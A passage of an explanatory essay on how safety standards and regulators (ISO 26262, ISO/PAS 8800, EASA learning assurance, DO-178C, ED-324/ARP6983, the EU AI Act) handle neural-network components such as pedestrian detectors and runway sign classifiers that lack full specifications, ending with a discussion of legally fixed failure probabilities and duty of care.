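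A person can also check the specification. Councilman and colleagues designed a formal language that reads almost like English, so users who can't program can confirm that a statement matches what they want. Their tool then checks generated Ansible programs against the confirmed statement. On 21 tasks, it verified 83 percent of the correct programs and identified 92 percent of the incorrect ones. The user approves one short statement instead of inspecting every program, which saves the most work when many programs must meet the same statement.

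All of these experiments concern programs, theorems and plans, whose vocabulary is already formal. "The last element of the list" has an exact meaning, and so does "the line that sets this key". A language model can just as easily write a formula for a faithful summary, where D is the document and s is a sentence of the summary:

∀s ∈ summary: Entails(D, s)

The formula follows the rules of logic and seems to express what the developer meant. But as with "Leg" in the definition of a pedestrian, a program can't evaluate "Entails" without another trained model or a person to read both texts.

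## How certification rules handle components without full specifications

Safety standards for software list methods that developers should use, such as inspecting the code or testing every requirement. Many of these methods need a specification. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, would remain usable without a specification.

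### What ISO 26262 loses

ISO 26262 gives each safety requirement a risk level from A (lowest) to D (highest). At each level, it recommends some methods and highly recommends others. The score for a risk level a is:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over the methods m. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. C is 1 if the method still works under the given condition and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if a level has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and one of the highly recommended methods stops working, the score is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6.

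Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four levels. They scored testing separately from verification, which here means methods such as inspection, proof and code analysis:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people can't understand the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

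Half the verification methods still work without a specification because reviewers can read the implementation. Someone reading a pedestrian classifier's logic could spot a mistake, since everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. Testing works almost as well when the implementation is unreadable, because a tester needs only the inputs and outputs.

A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki didn't score this combination, but any method that works with both missing must also work with only one missing, so the network's scores can't exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, not by how many faults it finds, so they don't measure how much less safe the network is.

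The loss is serious because ISO 26262 relies on careful software development rather than a measured error rate. For hardware, it accepts a very low failure rate because engineers can't eliminate random breakdowns. Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as requiring software developers to assess every failed test, at every risk level. If a detector were permitted to miss 7 percent of objects, its developers would have a great many failures to assess.

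### A partial specification plus requirements on the data

Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing the complete specification with two documents. The first is the strongest partial specification that developers can write. It can include conditions on the output, invariances, and facts about context, such as the fact that a figure in a shop window is probably a mannequin. The second sets requirements for the training, validation and test data, which must cover the range of possible inputs and include more examples where errors are more dangerous.

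Developers can use the partial specification to find wrongly labelled images, generate new ones, choose a type of network and check outputs while the car is moving. It can also supply a fallback. In one of Salay and Czarnecki's designs, if the network reports a pedestrian with low confidence, an ordinary program treats the object as a pedestrian as long as it is less than 8 feet tall. This rule would classify every litter bin as a pedestrian if it applied all the time. Limiting it to doubtful cases makes the car cautious but still usable, though the rule then doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong.

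They also want developers to work out why each test passed or failed. A detector that finds pedestrians by looking for a kerb could pass many tests and then miss someone crossing a car park.

Together, the two documents don't imply that the detector finds pedestrians, because the data requirements don't constrain what the network does with the data the developers collect. The rate of remaining errors has to stay below a maximum that depends on the risk level. If testing can't show that it does, Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to add other safeguards around the network.

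### Learning assurance

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has developed a similar replacement called *learning assurance*. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it as an extension of the usual development rules to data and training. Developers must find and correct errors in the learning process and show that the trained component performs at a stated level on inputs it hasn't seen.

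EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked out the steps together. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, arrange them in a "W", which adds a second "V" for learning to the usual one:

1. Set the requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect and label data that meets them.
3. Choose the measures of performance, the candidate networks and the training set-up.
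4. Train the candidates and pick the best.
5. Evaluate the chosen network on separate test data, and study its failures.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. Check that the converted network still performs as well, and that it is fast enough and fits in memory.
8. Check independently that the developers used the data correctly and that it matches the requirements.
9. Check the whole system against its own requirements.

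In ordinary development, developers write low-level requirements between the first step and the code. Here, they instead write data requirements based on an *operational design domain*, the declared conditions in which the component is meant to work. For a landing camera, these might include daylight and light rain but exclude snow.

Traceability also changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must be able to trace each version of a network to the data and training run that produced it. If a network misreads signs in fog, investigators can count the foggy images it was trained on, but they can't find the weights responsible or a low-level requirement that those weights violate.

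Two parts of the scheme remain unsettled. EASA wants developers to quantify how well performance will carry over to new inputs, but a research project is still investigating practical ways to do this. EASA also gives developers no further guidance on defining the operational design domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method. Because the data requirements depend on the domain, a mistake in defining it would affect everything that follows.

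EASA also limits the damage that learned components could do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first reject learned components at assurance levels A and B, where failures do the most harm, and any that keep learning in flight.

### A network as its own low-level requirement

The *Runway Sign Classifier* study tried to satisfy the existing rules of DO-178C instead of waiting for new ones. Its system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to find and read airport signs. It can alert the crew, or brake, if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. This function puts the system at level C, where developers must produce low-level requirements.

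The team counted the trained network as the low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues had adapted this idea from *model-based development*, in which engineers design a working model of the software and write or generate the code from it. Under DO-178C, a programmer must be able to write code directly from a low-level requirement, and a network meets this condition because it consists of simple arithmetic.

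The datasets serve as high-level requirements. Under written rules, they must include images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. A tool links each image to the rules it helps to satisfy. The published table of links covers 552 images, 48 of them in snow, and every rule listed has some images. But the conditions can occur in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, so at least 744 combinations have no image in the set.

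The team examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly and covered 4 more, which concern the final code, by testing the network itself. They couldn't meet the other 5 in the usual way. One of these requires engineers to trace low-level requirements to high-level ones, which is impossible when the low-level requirements are millions of weights. Another requires tests to reach every statement in the code, because untested code may do something nobody asked for. A network runs nearly all its code on every image, so one test can reach every statement without showing whether the network does anything unintended.

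Counting the network as its own requirement satisfies the wording of the rule but only part of its purpose. Engineers can compare the code on the aircraft with the trained network and find mistakes such as rounding errors introduced in conversion. But a low-level requirement should also let a reviewer judge whether the design does what the aircraft needs. The comparison can't show this, because correct code for a network trained on random labels would also pass. To show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, the team had to test the network on images, which again gives a measured success rate.

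For the objectives that the network couldn't meet, the team relied on redundancy. They trained two networks with different designs, written in different programming languages by different people, on images from two flight simulators. An ordinary program compares the results and withholds the output unless both networks read the same sign and the boxes they draw around it share at least 32 percent of the area they cover together. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 percent of the time.

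This arrangement catches an error only when the networks disagree, so a sign that both miss goes undetected. Both datasets follow the same written rules, which list dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk but not night, so both networks may have failed to learn to read signs at night. The study reports how closely the two networks' boxes overlap but not how often both make the same mistake, which the argument from redundancy depends on. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, independently written programs failed together far more often than expected by chance.

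The team also used redundancy to lower the assurance level of each network from C to D. EASA may not accept this. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency does not allow a learned component's assurance level to be lowered merely because the component is part of a larger system.

### New aviation rules are still in draft

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for learned components. It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page lists 31 December 2026 as the target publication date. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which presented the seventh draft, gave an earlier target of June 2026. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

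The seventh draft covers only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. If the safety analysis puts a component above level C, developers can't use the standard. This would exclude most systems that fly an aircraft without a pilot ready to take over. A second edition will cover more techniques, including *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error.

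The committee describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. SAE International and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. A model is therefore "correct" if it makes few enough mistakes, whereas the traditional view treats any failure to meet the specification as a fault. An investigator can't infer from the model's certificate that any particular output was right.

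EASA's own rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general standards for AI systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, developers can use EASA's concept papers, which it describes as a first set of usable objectives but not as definitive guidance. EASA (2026) has released a draft of the third paper, which also covers reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with nobody present.

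The FAA, the American regulator, prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one by Collins Aerospace, in which a small network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function. The FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network complies with the rules. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation, so the developers presumably had correct answers to compare it with, as the designers of ACAS Xu did. The case is therefore a poor guide to how the FAA would treat a network that interprets camera images.

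Researchers are already looking beyond level C. The FAA report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* builds a safety argument for a learned system at level A, where failure could be catastrophic. It uses the *Overarching Properties*, three general conditions that could replace a long list of objectives. Engineers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything extra it does is harmless. Defining the right behaviour is the difficult part for a camera network.

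### Standards for cars and the EU AI Act

A detector may miss a pedestrian while working exactly as its developers built it. Such a miss isn't the kind of malfunction that ISO 26262 covers. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough. In 2018, while that standard was still in preparation, Salay and Czarnecki noted that it addressed such limits through hazard analysis and vehicle tests but set no requirements for developing the software.

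ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, is meant to fill that gap for AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can later turn into a full standard or withdraw. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, set requirements for its data, and present the evidence in a structured argument. Salay and Czarnecki proposed a similar approach. The specification leaves developers to justify how many errors are acceptable.

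The EU AI Act also sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers to state the level and the measure used in the instructions. Users can then check a claim of 93 percent accuracy, for example, but the Act doesn't determine whether 93 percent is enough. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These rules don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes the rules for those industries. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

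### Fixing a failure probability in law

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs to which this limit applies. Developers would then have to show that their system stays below the limit. Levy and Perl want them to do so with RoMA and gRoMA, which estimate the probability of rare failures from near misses.

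A legal limit would take the decision away from developers, who often have no good reason for the figure they choose. It would also exclude some systems that process rules might let through, because a developer can document every image, follow all nine steps of the "W" and still end up with a detector that misses a fifth of pedestrians.

But an input domain defines only which inputs count, and a failure probability also depends on how often each one occurs. In the earlier example, the same detector met its requirement in the dry town but failed it in the wet one.

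Somebody therefore has to choose the distribution. If developers choose it, they can pass by including more sunny afternoons. An authority has no such incentive, but it would need to know how often cars meet pedestrians in each kind of weather, light and street, and to update the figures as cars and cities change. An authority using a single national distribution could also approve the detector for the wet town if rainy nights were rare enough elsewhere. A separate limit for each condition would protect the wet town, but the authority would have to decide which conditions to list.

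RoMA avoids the question by restricting the domain to noise around images the developer already has, so the legal limit would not cover the streets where the car drives. Because gRoMA leaves out images that the network misclassifies, a detector could meet the limit while consistently missing people in dark coats.

Even with the right distribution, a rate may be too weak as a *duty of care*, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. As the wheelchair example showed, a detector can miss a whole group of people and still meet its limit. Suppose the manufacturer knows that its detector misses wheelchair users and could probably fix it with a few thousand more training images. If meeting the limit were its whole duty, the manufacturer would have no legal reason to retrain the detector, and an injured wheelchair user might have no claim.

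In negligence cases, courts generally consider what precautions were available. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. Salay and Czarnecki's reading of ISO 26262 is closer to this approach than to a fixed failure rate, because it requires developers to assess each failed test, even if few tests fail.

Lawmakers could set a maximum failure rate and also require manufacturers to investigate known failures and correct those they can at reasonable cost. Courts would have to decide what cost is reasonable, as they already do for brakes and tyres.
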